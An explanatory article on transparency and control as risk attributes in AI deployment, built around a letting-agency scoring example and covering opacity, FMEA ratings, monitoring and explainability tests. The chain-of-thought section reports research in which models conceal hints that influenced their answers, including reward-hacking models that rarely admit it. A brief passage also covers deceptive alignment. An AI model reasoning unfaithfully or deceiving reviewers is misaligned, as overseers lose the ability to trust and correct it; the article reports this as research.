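# Transparency and control over models and data as risk attributes in AI deployment

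## What are transparency and control as risk attributes?

Transparency and control are properties of an artificial intelligence (AI) system in use. Transparency is the degree to which the people who need information about the system can get it and understand it. Control is the practical ability to inspect, change or stop the system, and to trace or correct the data behind it. An organisation that buys or rents AI from another company may have little of either, so it may be unable to explain an output, find out how the developer built the system, or alter it. A lack of transparency or control does not injure anyone directly, but it affects how much harm the system's faults can cause. Several catalogues of AI risk include it for this reason, though they disagree about how to classify it.

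Suppose a letting agency buys a model that scores applications for flats. The firm that trained the model is the developer. The agency, which uses the scores in its decisions, is the deployer, and the applicants are the affected people. An auditor may examine the system on behalf of any of them, and a regulator enforces the laws that apply to it. One organisation can hold two of these roles. The European Union's AI Act, as reproduced by Digital Policy Alert, defines a deployer as whoever uses a system "under its authority", while a "provider" includes anyone who has a system developed and puts it into service under their own name, so an agency that commissioned its own branded model would be both.

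Now suppose the model marks applicants down whenever they leave the previous-landlord box empty, because in its training data an empty box usually went with unpaid rent. This is a fault, meaning a defect in the system or in how people use it that can lead to harm. The fault exists even in a week when every applicant fills in the box. Harm occurs when a first-time renter with a steady income loses a flat because of it. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page.

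A risk attribute is a property of a system or its setting that changes the likelihood, size or duration of harm but is not itself a harm. For example, the agency's staff see a score but not the reasons for it. Applicants lose flats because of the empty-box rule, not because the reasons are missing. But staff who cannot see the rule have little cause to question it, and the longer it runs, the more applicants it turns away. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (Steimers and Schneider, 2022), a paper from a German institute for occupational safety, names three factors that determine a workplace risk: exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. Transparency and control mostly affect the third.

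### What each consists of

The Alan Turing Institute's *Transparency and Explainability* course page gives two everyday senses of transparency. A thing is transparent if you can see through it, or if it is open to inspection and free from secrets. In an AI system, the first sense corresponds roughly to explainability and the second to documentation.

Explainability is the degree to which someone can state the reasons for a model's output correctly and in terms that a given audience understands. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives two examples in its *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025). One is a formula for house prices:

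price = 100,000 + 50 × floor area in square metres + 10,000 × number of rooms + 30,000 × postcode score

The formula values a home of 80 square metres with three rooms and a postcode score of 2 at 194,000, and a reader can see from it that one point of postcode score is worth as much as three rooms. The other example, a neural network that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays, has no such readable formula. A method called LIME can still alter the image slightly, record how the prediction changes, and fit a simple model around that one prediction. The radiologist gets a heatmap of the regions that mattered to the prediction. Steimers and Schneider warn that this kind of information about how a system reached its decision can be clear and coherent but still inaccurate or incomplete, so the word "correctly" in the definition matters.

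Documentation is the written record of how people made, tested, changed and used a model and its training data. The house-price formula could be perfectly explainable but have no documentation, in which case there might be nobody who knows which sales its numbers came from, or from what year.

Control over the model is the practical ability to inspect, freeze, change, roll back or stop it. Control over the data is the practical ability to inspect, trace, correct or remove the model's training data or the data it receives in use. Both are matters of degree, and holding a dataset does not give full control over its effects. The EDPS gives the example of Jane Doe, who wants her data deleted. Her record is relatively easy to find if the developer kept a well-structured training set. But nobody can say which parameters of a deep neural network represent her data, and the same parameters might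 also represent other people.

"Control" also has an older meaning in safety engineering that is easy to confuse with this one. Steimers and Schneider list the "degree of automation and control", meaning how far a system runs without human supervision. A clerk at the letting agency who can overrule a score has control in that sense, but cannot remove the empty-box rule, which will still affect later applicants.

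A deployment can have some of these properties and lack others. The agency would have strong control over an open-weights model, whose developer has published the trained parameters so that others can run and modify it. The agency could install the model on its own machines, freeze it, retrain it or switch it off. But if the developer keeps the training data secret, the agency still cannot trace the empty-box rule to the records that produced it. Conversely, a developer might supply full records of data, tests and known weaknesses for a model that runs only on the developer's servers, where the agency can only send inputs and read outputs. If the agency learns from those records that the model scores first-time renters badly, it can only work around the model, ask the developer to repair it, or stop using it.

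Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk Atlas*, a catalogue from IBM, note that having the training data "is not enough" because, without a record of how people cleaned, modified or generated it, the model's behaviour is harder to understand and fix. The catalogue also says that lack of access to training data limits the kinds of explanation available and makes them more likely to be wrong. A deployer therefore has to look at each property separately, but should expect a weakness in one to weaken the others.

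### Three causes of opacity

Opacity, or lack of transparency, can come from secrecy, missing records or technical complexity. The developer may decline to tell the letting agency how it trained the model. It may have no record of which data it used, and the engineer who remembered may have left. Or it may share everything it has, and still nobody can follow how millions of parameters combine to produce one applicant's score.

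An AI system can be opaque because its operator chooses to keep it secret. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) cites Pasquale's work on financial and search algorithms, which their operators concealed even though they were not too complex for outsiders to understand. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) calls this kind of opacity "shallow" and treats it as a matter of power. Opacity caused by complexity remains even after full disclosure. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) describes experts, and even a system's creators, who have the source code, parameters and datasets but still find it difficult or impossible to see how these produce a decision. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that the opacity of modern models is intrinsic to their mathematics and "not merely a product of secrecy or inadequate documentation".

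How much weight complexity deserves is debatable. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that any system based on neural networks, including large language models, is opaque both in practice and in principle. That seems right if the goal is a complete account of the computation, but less clearly so for every question a deployer might ask. For example, the agency could discover the empty-box rule by submitting the same application with the box empty and then with it filled in.

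The remedy for opacity depends on its cause. A contract clause or a legal order can end secrecy quickly, but it doesn't help if no records exist. Someone then has to reconstruct the history or do without it. Complexity calls for a simpler model or a method of explanation. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) makes part of this point, arguing that intentional secrecy can be hard to solve, and that people may sometimes not want it solved, whereas tools that produce explanations can help with the technical kinds of opacity. An explanation tool won't help an agency if the developer is withholding a test report.

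The best-known classification of opacity, in Burrell's *How the machine ‘thinks’* (2016), does not include missing records. It distinguishes corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and a form that *Data over dialogue* (2025) restates as "cognitive mismatch", where no account of the system's reasoning fits within human understanding. Technical illiteracy differs from the other two because it describes the person looking at the system. A programmer can read source code that is opaque to the letting agent.

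### Transparent to whom?

How transparent a system is therefore depends on the audience. The rejected applicant would learn nothing from a file of model weights, but if she learns that the agency had no previous landlord's name for her, she can explain that she has never rented before. An auditor would get little from one applicant's reason, but could use the weights, the training records and the full set of past scores to work out how many people the rule has affected.

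Steimers and Schneider sort the information by who needs it. Developers need design decisions, algorithms and training methods. Auditors and certifiers need all of that, plus where, when and why the data was collected. Users need the system's basic functions, objectives and known constraints. Too much information can confuse people. In medicine, the joint statement of radiology societies *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology* puts deployers first among those who need to know a tool's purpose, operating conditions and expected accuracy, and adds that patients should know when AI is in use.

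Some of the confusion over vocabulary also comes from writing for different audiences. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines the main terms in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its voluntary risk framework, and its definitions differ from the European ones.

| Source | Transparency | Explainability | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steimers and Schneider | Appropriate information reaches the relevant stakeholders | The system expresses the main factors behind its results in a form people understand | No separate definition |
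| NIST | Information about the system and its outputs is available ("what happened") | An account of the mechanisms of operation ("how") | The meaning of an output in its context ("why") |
| EDPS | The duty to give meaningful information to the people whose data the system processes | Reasons for a particular decision, mainly for end users | A grasp of the model's inner workings, mainly for experts |

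NIST and the EDPS come close to swapping the meanings of "explainability" and "interpretability". A purchasing contract that demands an "interpretable" model could therefore require the developer to show how the model works, or only to say what an output means, depending on which definition applies. Under the EDPS's usage, an institution could also understand its system thoroughly and still fail on transparency because it told the affected people nothing.

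### Where risk catalogues put it

Steimers and Schneider list eight sources of risk. Three concern ethics: fairness, privacy, and the degree of automation and control. The other five concern reliability and robustness: the complexity of the task and its environment, the degree of transparency and explainability, security, system hardware, and technological maturity. They tested the list against fatal accidents by asking whether an assessor using it would have found the technical failings that investigators later identified. The test showed that hardware was missing, so they added it.

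Treating opacity as a source of risk makes it a matter of degree and context. The assessor asks what could go wrong for users or experts in a given application if they cannot understand the system, and may accept a black box where little is at stake or where a more explainable model would make worse decisions. Of the catalogues, this one comes closest to the idea of a risk attribute, but none of its eight entries covers whether the deployer can change the model or correct its data. An agency could therefore complete the list without recording that it can do neither.

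Bagehorn and colleagues instead list "lack of model transparency" as a separate risk, alongside hallucination and toxic output. They include both insufficient documentation of a model's design, development and evaluation and a lack of insight into its inner workings, and they warn that missing information can make it harder to evaluate risks, change the model or reuse it. IBM's *Lack of model transparency risk for AI*, the online version, places the entry under governance. Listing the risk separately makes it easier to assign it an owner and a plan, but can lead to double counting. A secret training set can fall under at least four of the Atlas's entries (lack of training data transparency, lack of data transparency, inaccessible training data, untraceable attribution), so a deployer who adds up entries will count one developer's refusal to disclose its data as four problems. The total would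 also include each of them alongside harmful output, even though they don't hurt people in the same way.

The EDPS goes further and treats interpretability and explainability as prerequisites, a "sine qua non", for an EU institution to meet its data-protection duties. High accuracy cannot make up for their absence, because an institution that does not understand its system will struggle to show that the system is accurate or fair. Read strictly, this would rule out many neural networks. But the guidance then lists an "uninterpretable or unexplainable AI system" as a risk like the others, and a well-documented black box could satisfy the measures it proposes, which are documentation, methods such as LIME, and statistical analysis of the outputs. The risk has a firmer consequence when an institution is choosing a system. The EDPS attaches it to the selection stage of a purchase, before the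 institution has committed itself, and says that an institution unable to reduce a system's risks by reasonable means has to find a different solution.

Opacity can also be treated as an obstacle to measuring risk, which makes it awkward to score. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) lists "inscrutability", which covers limited explainability, missing documentation and inherent uncertainty, among these obstacles, and cautions that failure to measure a risk does not show that the risk is either high or low. On that view, the letting agency's ignorance should widen the range of its estimate but not necessarily raise the midpoint, since the model may be fair. NIST also observes that a transparent system can be inaccurate or unfair, but that it is difficult to find out whether an opaque one is.

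## How does opacity make a fault more harmful?

A fault goes on causing harm until someone repairs it or switches the system off, and opacity usually makes that take longer. A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how much the delay can matter:

harm = harmful outputs per day × loss per output × days until the repair works

Suppose a chain of letting agencies uses the scoring model for 100 decisions a day and gets four of them wrong, at an average cost to the applicant of $500. Applicants then lose $2,000 a day in total. If the chain has a working repair after 30 days, the loss is $60,000. If the repair takes 270 days, the loss is $540,000 at the same error rate.

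Real losses are less regular than this. An applicant refused at one branch may get the same score at the next, so her losses can grow with time. But the multiplication captures how a risk attribute works. If the model makes no harmful errors, the first factor is zero and a long delay does no harm.

### From the first wrong decision to a working repair

Someone has to notice a fault, trace it to its cause, repair it and check that the repair worked. Engineers who run large computing services time similar stages. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) measured the time from a fault's onset to its detection, from detection to diagnosis, and from onset to mitigation, the point at which the service is healthy again.

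Three Microsoft employees studied 156 severe incidents in the company's language-model services between April and June 2025. Automatic alarms caught about 74% of them before a customer complained. About the same share of incidents produced a server error with the code 500, which software can easily count. The empty-box rule would be harder for such alarms to catch because it produces no error code, and the score it distorts arrives on time and looks like any other.

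Monitors seem to be worse at catching faults in AI services. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which also uses Microsoft's records, found that people reported 38.3% of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services, against 13.7% in its other cloud services. Invalid outputs were often reported by users. Some of the gap is probably because nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview.

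Explainability can shorten this stage if the agency's staff see the reasons for a score and recognise a bad reason. Documentation can also shorten it by listing known weaknesses for staff to check for. Without either, the agency may have to wait for complaints, and an applicant who doesn't know why she was refused has little on which to base one.

A fault is harder to trace when one symptom has several possible causes. Chen and colleagues give the example of an unexpected model output, which could come from faulty hardware, a wrong setting, a bug or misuse. At the agency, the online form might be sending an empty box to the model as a zero, which the model treats as a terrible reference. Or the model might have learned the rule from its training data. A description of the input format would show within minutes whether the form was the cause, and control over the data would help the agency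 investigate the training. An agency with neither might redesign its form and find a month later that nothing has improved.

Chen and colleagues found that engineers resolved incidents faster when a written troubleshooting guide existed. This is some evidence that documentation saves time, though companies tend to write guides for familiar problems, which would be quicker to solve anyway.

Repair depends mostly on control over the model. The Microsoft engineers often restored service without correcting the underlying error. Bugs caused 21.5% of the generative AI incidents, but only 7.6% of the fixes were changes to code. In 15.2% of cases the engineers rolled back to an earlier version, which requires having kept that version and being able to install it. Even with full control, repair could be slow. In Ranganathan and colleagues' data, a quarter of incidents took longer than about 32 hours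 from onset to mitigation in April 2025, and longer than about 49 hours in May. A letting agency that rents its model has to persuade the developer that the fault exists, and then wait its turn. If the agency can switch the model off and go back to clerks, the harm from the model stops on the day someone notices the fault, however long the repair takes.

The last stage, checking whether a repair worked, is easy to forget. If complaints fall after a repair, the repair may have worked, or fewer people may have applied for flats that month. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) uses records of self-driving cars in California to show how misleading a raw count can be. It measures disengagements, when a car leaves autonomous mode, per mile driven. Under a simple statistical model, Waymo's rate seemed to be falling slightly. But the trend was indistinguishable from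 no change once the analysis allowed for how unevenly the disengagements were scattered.

To judge a repair, the agency therefore needs to know how many applications the model scored before and after it, and which version scored each one. It also needs the model to remain unchanged while it measures the repair's effect. Pan and colleagues note that evidence about one configuration may no longer hold once a prompt, model or tool changes. If the developer updates the model again a week after the repair, the agency cannot tell which change's effect it is measuring.

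### Why outcomes are slow evidence

An agency that can't see reasons, records or the inside of the model can still look at results. It could keep clerks deciding some applications without the score, then compare error rates. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes this kind of comparison between two samples as the basis for monitoring medical AI, and notes that the labels it needs are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". A label is the correct answer for a case, and for the agency, getting one means that someone has to go back over the application, call the references and establish whether the decision was right.

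Suppose the clerks get 2% of decisions wrong and the model gets 4% wrong. The model's error rate is twice as high, but errors are rare under both, so a small sample will often fail to show the difference. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, a guide for surgeons planning clinical trials, give a standard formula for the number of cases needed in each group:

n = [z₁ × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z₂ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

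Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and p̄ is their average. The value of z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at 5% significance, which is the chance of a false alarm if the rates are equal. The value of z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With rates of 2% and 4%, the agency needs about 1,140 labelled cases per group. If it can label 100 per group each month, this takes more than eleven months, and it still has a one-in-five chance of missing the fault. At $2,000 a day, eleven months costs applicants about $670,000.

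Larger faults show up sooner. If the model were wrong 6% of the time, the agency would need about 380 cases per group by the same formula, which would take just under four months to collect. The agency could also use a sequential test, which allows for repeated looks at the results, and stop as soon as the evidence was strong enough.

Documentation can help even within this purely statistical approach. Suppose the developer had tested the model thoroughly on similar applicants and recorded an error rate of 2%. The agency could then test its own cases against that figure instead of a comparison group. It would need about 480 cases, which would take less than five months. This works only if the developer's test applicants resemble the agency's. NIST warns that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that emerge in operation.

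These calculations assume that labels arrive as soon as someone requests them. In many uses they arrive much later, because the correct answer depends on something that hasn't happened yet. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the wait a "blind period". It lasts days or weeks in card fraud, where customers have to spot the charge and report it, and it can last years in medicine.

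*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) includes a small simulation of how late labels affect an alarm. The alarm was set to go off when a classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that are correct, fell by more than 5%. With instant labels, it went off soon after the decline began. With labels a week late it lagged by several steps, and with labels a month late it never went off. But a month was 18 steps long and the simulation ended after 20, so the alarm might well have gone off later, though the fault would have been doing harm in the meantime.

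During the blind period, deployers often watch the inputs and scores for unusual changes. Solozobov tested this method on about 590,000 card transactions with artificial changes added. It detected every change that altered the mix of transactions, but none that altered only their outcomes. At the letting agency, a new rent subsidy could make first-time renters much more reliable payers without changing anything on their application forms. The method would also miss the empty-box rule if it was in the model from the first day, because there would be no change to detect.

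Inspection can be much faster if the fault is visible in the model or its records. The agency can submit one application twice in minutes, with the landlord box empty and then filled, but it has to know which box to suspect. Testing each box on a 40-box form this way takes 40 pairs of applications, or an afternoon, but there are 780 possible pairs of empty boxes to test. If the developer had noted that empty landlord fields coincided with unpaid rent in the training data, the agency could go straight to the right test.

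Inspection would not reveal the effect of the rent subsidy, though, because the model has not changed and its records are accurate. A shift in the score also would not show how many refusals were mistaken. The agency still needs data on outcomes to determine that, but it can start repairing the fault while it collects the data.

### Rating how hard a fault is to detect

Engineers have long used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which gives more weight to failures that are hard to detect. A team lists the ways a product or process could fail, with the causes and effects of each. It then rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often the cause arises) and detection, where a higher rating means the failure is harder to detect. Traditionally, the team multiplies the three ratings to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, and works on the failures with the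 highest numbers first.

Suppose the agency rates the empty-box fault 8 for severity and 3 for occurrence. If staff can see the reasons for each score, they might rate detection 2, which gives 8 × 3 × 2 = 48. If they see only the score, they might rate detection 9, and opacity alone would raise the result to 8 × 3 × 9 = 216.

We can't conclude from these ratings that opacity makes the risk four and a half times as large. Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, objects to multiplying the ratings because they are ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad, and multiplication only makes sense on a scale with equal steps and a true zero. He describes two faults that both score 360 under the car industry's criteria, even though one makes a car dangerous without warning and the other spoils its fit and finish. The delay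 formula avoids this problem because dollars, days and numbers of decisions can all be multiplied, but a deployer may have to guess at them.

The same small change in a rating can also change the product by very different amounts. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, give the example of two failures that both score 192. The first is rated 3 for severity, 8 for probability and 8 for detectability, and the second is rated 8, 3 and 8. Adding one point of severity raises the first score by 64 and the second by 24.

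The car industry has since moved away from using the product of the three ratings. The fourth edition of the manual from the Automotive Industry Action Group, a US trade body, suggested that companies should not use it as their main way of assessing risk (AIAG, 2008). In 2019 the group and its German counterpart, the VDA, published a joint handbook that replaces the product with tables of "action priority" (AIAG, 2019). A team looks up its three ratings and reads off High, Medium or Low. *Action Priority in new FMEA as factor for Resources Management* (Anackovski, Kuzmanov and Pasic, 2021) reproduces the table, which gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection.

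| Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Old product | Action priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 2 | 48 | Low |
| 8 | 3 | 9 | 216 | Medium |
| 10 | 6 | 2 | 120 | High |
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 120 | Low |
| 10 | 2 | 10 | 200 | High |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 100 | Low |

Under the new system, opacity still raises the empty-box fault from Low to Medium priority, but its effect now depends on severity. At a severity of 2 or 3, the priority is Low however hard the fault is to detect. The labels also mean something different from the old numbers. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, stresses that they rank the need for action and do not measure the size of the risk. If the rating is High, the team must improve its controls or justify in writing why the present ones are adequate.

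Neither version has a rating for repair. An agency that would spot a fault within a day but could do nothing about it would still get a good detection score. Pan and colleagues, who adapt FMEA to AI, add recoverability as a separate measure, which includes the average time to repair a failure and how often a rollback succeeds. FMEA needs some addition of this kind when it is used to score an AI system, or the result will not reflect weak control.

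### Opacity also makes the risk harder to estimate

Opacity increases the harm from a fault by making the fault last longer. Separately, it makes a deployer less certain how large the risk is.

Suppose a reviewer checks 100 of the letting chain's decisions and finds four wrong. The best estimate of the error rate is 4%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.1% to 9.9%. For a fault that lasts 30 days, the estimated loss is still $60,000, with a range from about $16,500 to $149,000. Now suppose the developer hands over the results of a test in which the model got 400 of 10,000 similar applications wrong. The estimate remains $60,000, but the range shrinks to between about $54,000 and $66,000. The chain now knows its risk more precisely, though the model is no safer and the repair no faster. An off switch, by contrast, can reduce the harm without revealing the error rate.

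Opacity can also leave faults off the list. Shebl and colleagues checked two hospital teams' FMEAs on the use of two antibiotics against 22 incidents in the hospitals' records. The teams had foreseen the type of failure in 13 of the incidents. Seven of the nine they missed were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure. The staff were experienced and were analysing a process they could watch. A team analysing a model it can't inspect, trained on data it hasn't seen, will probably miss more.

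The uncertainty matters most for rare and severe failures. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies the method to deceptive alignment, in which a model learns to win its reviewers' approval by tricking them. It rates the severity as catastrophic, the occurrence as "low but non-zero" and the chance of detection as extremely low, and concludes that the failure deserves significant investment. In the 2019 table, that conclusion depends on how a team turns "low" into a number. When severity and detection are both 10, lowering the occurrence score from 2 to 1 changes the priority from High to Low. If the model is opaque, the team may have no good way to choose between those two scores.

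When a system is opaque, the agency should work out the priority at both ends of the plausible range of occurrence ratings, rather than automatically raising the rating. The detection rating already reflects how hard faults will be to find, so raising the occurrence rating too would count the same lack of information twice. If both ends give the same priority, the missing information doesn't affect the decision. If one end gives High and the other gives Low, the agency knows which document or test to ask the developer for.

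## How can explainability be measured, and does it help people catch errors?

An explanation can help the letting agency's staff catch the empty-box fault only if it gives the model's actual reason for the score and makes them question that score. Researchers test the first condition by comparing explanations with the model, and the second by running experiments with people. The experiments have had mixed results. Explanations often make people more willing to accept an output, whether it is right or wrong, and they have helped most where people could quickly check them against something else.

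### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

Some models are simple enough to read directly, while the rest need a separate method to produce an explanation afterwards. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) puts linear formulas and decision trees in the first group and deep neural networks in the second. The EDPS's house-price formula is an example of a readable model, and its X-ray heatmap is an example of an explanation produced afterwards.

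When a model is simple enough to read, people can see how it works directly instead of relying on a separate explanation that could be wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) built a model that priced New York flats from two features, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. It accounted for 82% of the variation in prices, and a version with six more features was hardly more accurate. Simplicity will reduce accuracy more on some other tasks, and some, such as reading chest X-rays, can't be done with a short formula.

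A model can also be fully visible and still hard to follow. In the same research, people who saw all eight coefficients of the larger model were worse at predicting its output than people who saw none.

An explanation added after a model has produced its output can be wrong about the model. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* argues that such an explanation can still be useful, and points out that human experts' explanations often don't match how they reached their judgments either. The argument is persuasive when a radiologist is deciding about one patient, because she can examine the highlighted part of the image herself. It is less persuasive when an agency is looking for a fault, because an explanation that names the wrong rule will lead the agency to investigate that rule.

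### Dividing a score among its causes

One common kind of added explanation assigns each input a share of the output it helped produce. The method comes from game theory, where the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among members who contribute unequally.

Suppose the letting agency's model gives an applicant a score of 30 out of 100. She left the landlord box empty and started her job three months ago. The agency compares her with a reference applicant who named a landlord and has been in the same job for five years. Everything else on the two forms is the same, and the model gives these scores:

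| Landlord box | Time in job | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Filled | Five years | 70 |
| Empty | Five years | 50 |
| Filled | Three months | 60 |
| Empty | Three months | 30 |

We need to divide the 40-point gap between the box and the job. If we start from the reference applicant and empty the box first, the score falls by 20, and changing the job then lowers it by another 20. If we change the job first, the score falls by only 10, and emptying the box then lowers it by another 30. Each feature's Shapley value is its average effect over the two orders, so the box gets −25 and the job gets −15, which add up to the whole gap.

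For any number of features n, the value for feature i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

S is a set of features that does not include i, and |S| is the number of features in it. The score v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest keep the reference values. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The sum runs over every possible S. With two features, both weights are ½, so the box gets ½ × (50 − 70) + ½ × (30 − 60) = −25.

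An exact calculation needs a score for every combination of features. A form with 40 boxes has about 1.1 trillion combinations, so practical tools estimate the values from a sample of them.

The result also depends on the reference. If the agency compares the applicant with someone who has also been in a job for three months but did name a landlord, the gap is 30 points, and the tool attributes all of it to the box and none to the job. Neither attribution is wrong, because each explains a different comparison. But a clerk who sees only the list of reasons can't tell which comparison the tool made.

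### Testing an explanation against the model

Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the model does. The agency can test it by using the explanation to predict the model's output for similar applicants. If, according to the explanation, an empty landlord box lowers the score by 25 points and a new job lowers it by 15, someone with an empty box and five years in a job should score 45, and someone with a landlord and a new job should score 55. The model actually gives them 50 and 60. The explanation is exact for the original applicant but five points too low for each of these two, because the two features together lower the score by more than the sum of their separate effects. A fidelity score averages such errors over many cases, and it usually gets worse as the test includes applicants less like the original.

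An explanation method is stable if similar cases get similar explanations. If the applicant asks for a flat that costs a dollar more and the main reason given changes from the landlord box to the job, something is probably wrong. But if the model has a cut-off at that exact rent, a faithful explanation should change there too, so the tester has to check how much the model's score changed. Some tools, including LIME, alter the input at random, so even two runs on the same case can give different explanations.

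A third test removes the features that the explanation cites and measures the effect on the output. Filling in the applicant's landlord box raises her score from 30 to 60, and changing her time in the job to five years raises it from 30 to 50. If the explanation is accurate, these increases should be larger than the changes from altering features it doesn't cite, such as her phone number.

Removing a feature can give misleading results when another feature carries the same information. Suppose the form also asks for the number of previous tenancies. A tester who fills in the landlord box but leaves that number at zero might see no change and conclude that the box didn't matter. The test also describes an applicant with a previous landlord but no previous tenancy. The training data may never have included such a case, so the model could be responding to the odd combination.

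All three tests compare the explanation with the model, and none checks whether the model is right. An explanation that correctly reports the empty-box rule would pass all three, but a person would still have to recognise that the rule is unfair.

### When a language model writes out its reasoning

Suppose the agency replaces its scoring model with a large language model that writes several paragraphs about each application and then recommends a decision. This text, called a chain of thought, is an output of the model, just as the recommendation is. It reads like an account of how the model reached its answer, but training that rewards correct answers does not require the text to mention everything that influenced them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines faithfulness as the extent to which the written steps correspond to the mechanisms the model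 used.

*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes four tests that Lanham and colleagues developed to check whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. A tester can ask for the answer without any reasoning, insert a mistake into the reasoning, reword it, or replace it with meaningless filler. If the answer depends on the reasoning, a mistake should change the answer and a rewording should not. If the answer stays the same with filler, the model did not need the reasoning text. Lanham and colleagues found that the results varied across models and tasks.

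*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites Parcalabescu and Frank's argument that these tests measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not how the model works internally. For example, a model might be able to answer an easy question without writing out its reasoning, but still use that reasoning when it does write it out.

Anthropic tried a different approach in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). Its researchers planted hints in questions and checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned them. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which later repeated the test on other models, reports that the questions came from two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and the harder GPQA, and that the six kinds of hint included an expert's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given before, and an answer key obtained without permission.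 When a hint had influenced the answer, the reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model.

Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so length is not a sign that an explanation is complete. Further training that rewarded correct answers made the reasoning only modestly more faithful before the gains levelled off. When training led a model to exploit hints for reward, the model mentioned the hints in its reasoning less than 2% of the time.

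Young put similar hints to 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. This rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended little on model size. It also varied with the hint, at 79.4% for the unauthorised answer key but only 35.5% for a supposed earlier answer.

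The two sets of results are hard to compare. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice Anthropic's figure, and suggests that more explicit hints, a looser definition of acknowledgment and updates to the model could explain the gap. The results also depend heavily on how the text is judged. Young's main figures come from a single language model as the judge. A second method, which combined keyword searches with a panel of three other models, gave 82.6% overall. For Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%. A deployer should therefore not treat a published faithfulness rate as a fixed property of a model.

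It also matters which text the deployer sees. Young searched for hint-related keywords in the models' working text and final answers, and found them in about 87.5% of working texts and 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. An agency whose supplier shows it only the final answer could miss an influence that nearly always appears in the working text.

Planted hints are artificial, but unfaithful reasoning also occurs without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* used ordinary test questions and looked for signs such as a model defending the same answer to two contradictory questions. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) instead tests whether the answer needs each written step and whether the steps are enough to produce it. Because the method needs only black-box access, it works on closed models such as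 GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, which are among the 16 leading models tested. The paper also cites work in which corrupting a step had no effect on the answer once the reasoning was 70% to 85% complete.

Readers can catch a recurring fault even if the reasoning seldom mentions it. If the empty-box rule appears in the reasoning for a quarter of the cases it affects, and the cases are independent, someone who reads ten affected cases has a 94% chance of seeing it at least once. If it appears in 2%, the chance is 18%. Reading the reasoning is therefore worthwhile, but finding no sign of a fault is weak evidence that no fault exists.

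Researchers can also examine the numbers inside a model instead of its text. One method is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect what information those numbers contain. Young cites work that used probes to look for information about an answer's correctness that was missing from the written reasoning, and suggests that such inspection could expose gaps the text doesn't show. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a 2026 finding that models settle on answers before they generate the reasoning, which readers couldn't tell from the text alone.

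A probe shows that information is present in a model, but not that the model used it. To test whether it did, a researcher has to alter the internal values and see whether the output changes. Even then, the result usually answers one narrow question and does not fully explain how the model turned an application into a recommendation. These methods also require the model's weights, so an agency that rents its model would have to rely on the developer or on an auditor with access.

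### Rating transparency for each audience

The tests above apply to one explanation or one kind of text. A deployer choosing between products may want a rating for the whole system, but few are available. McCormack and Bendechache (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, found that surveys of fairness offered the most developed measures, with little comparable for the other principles they examined, including transparency.

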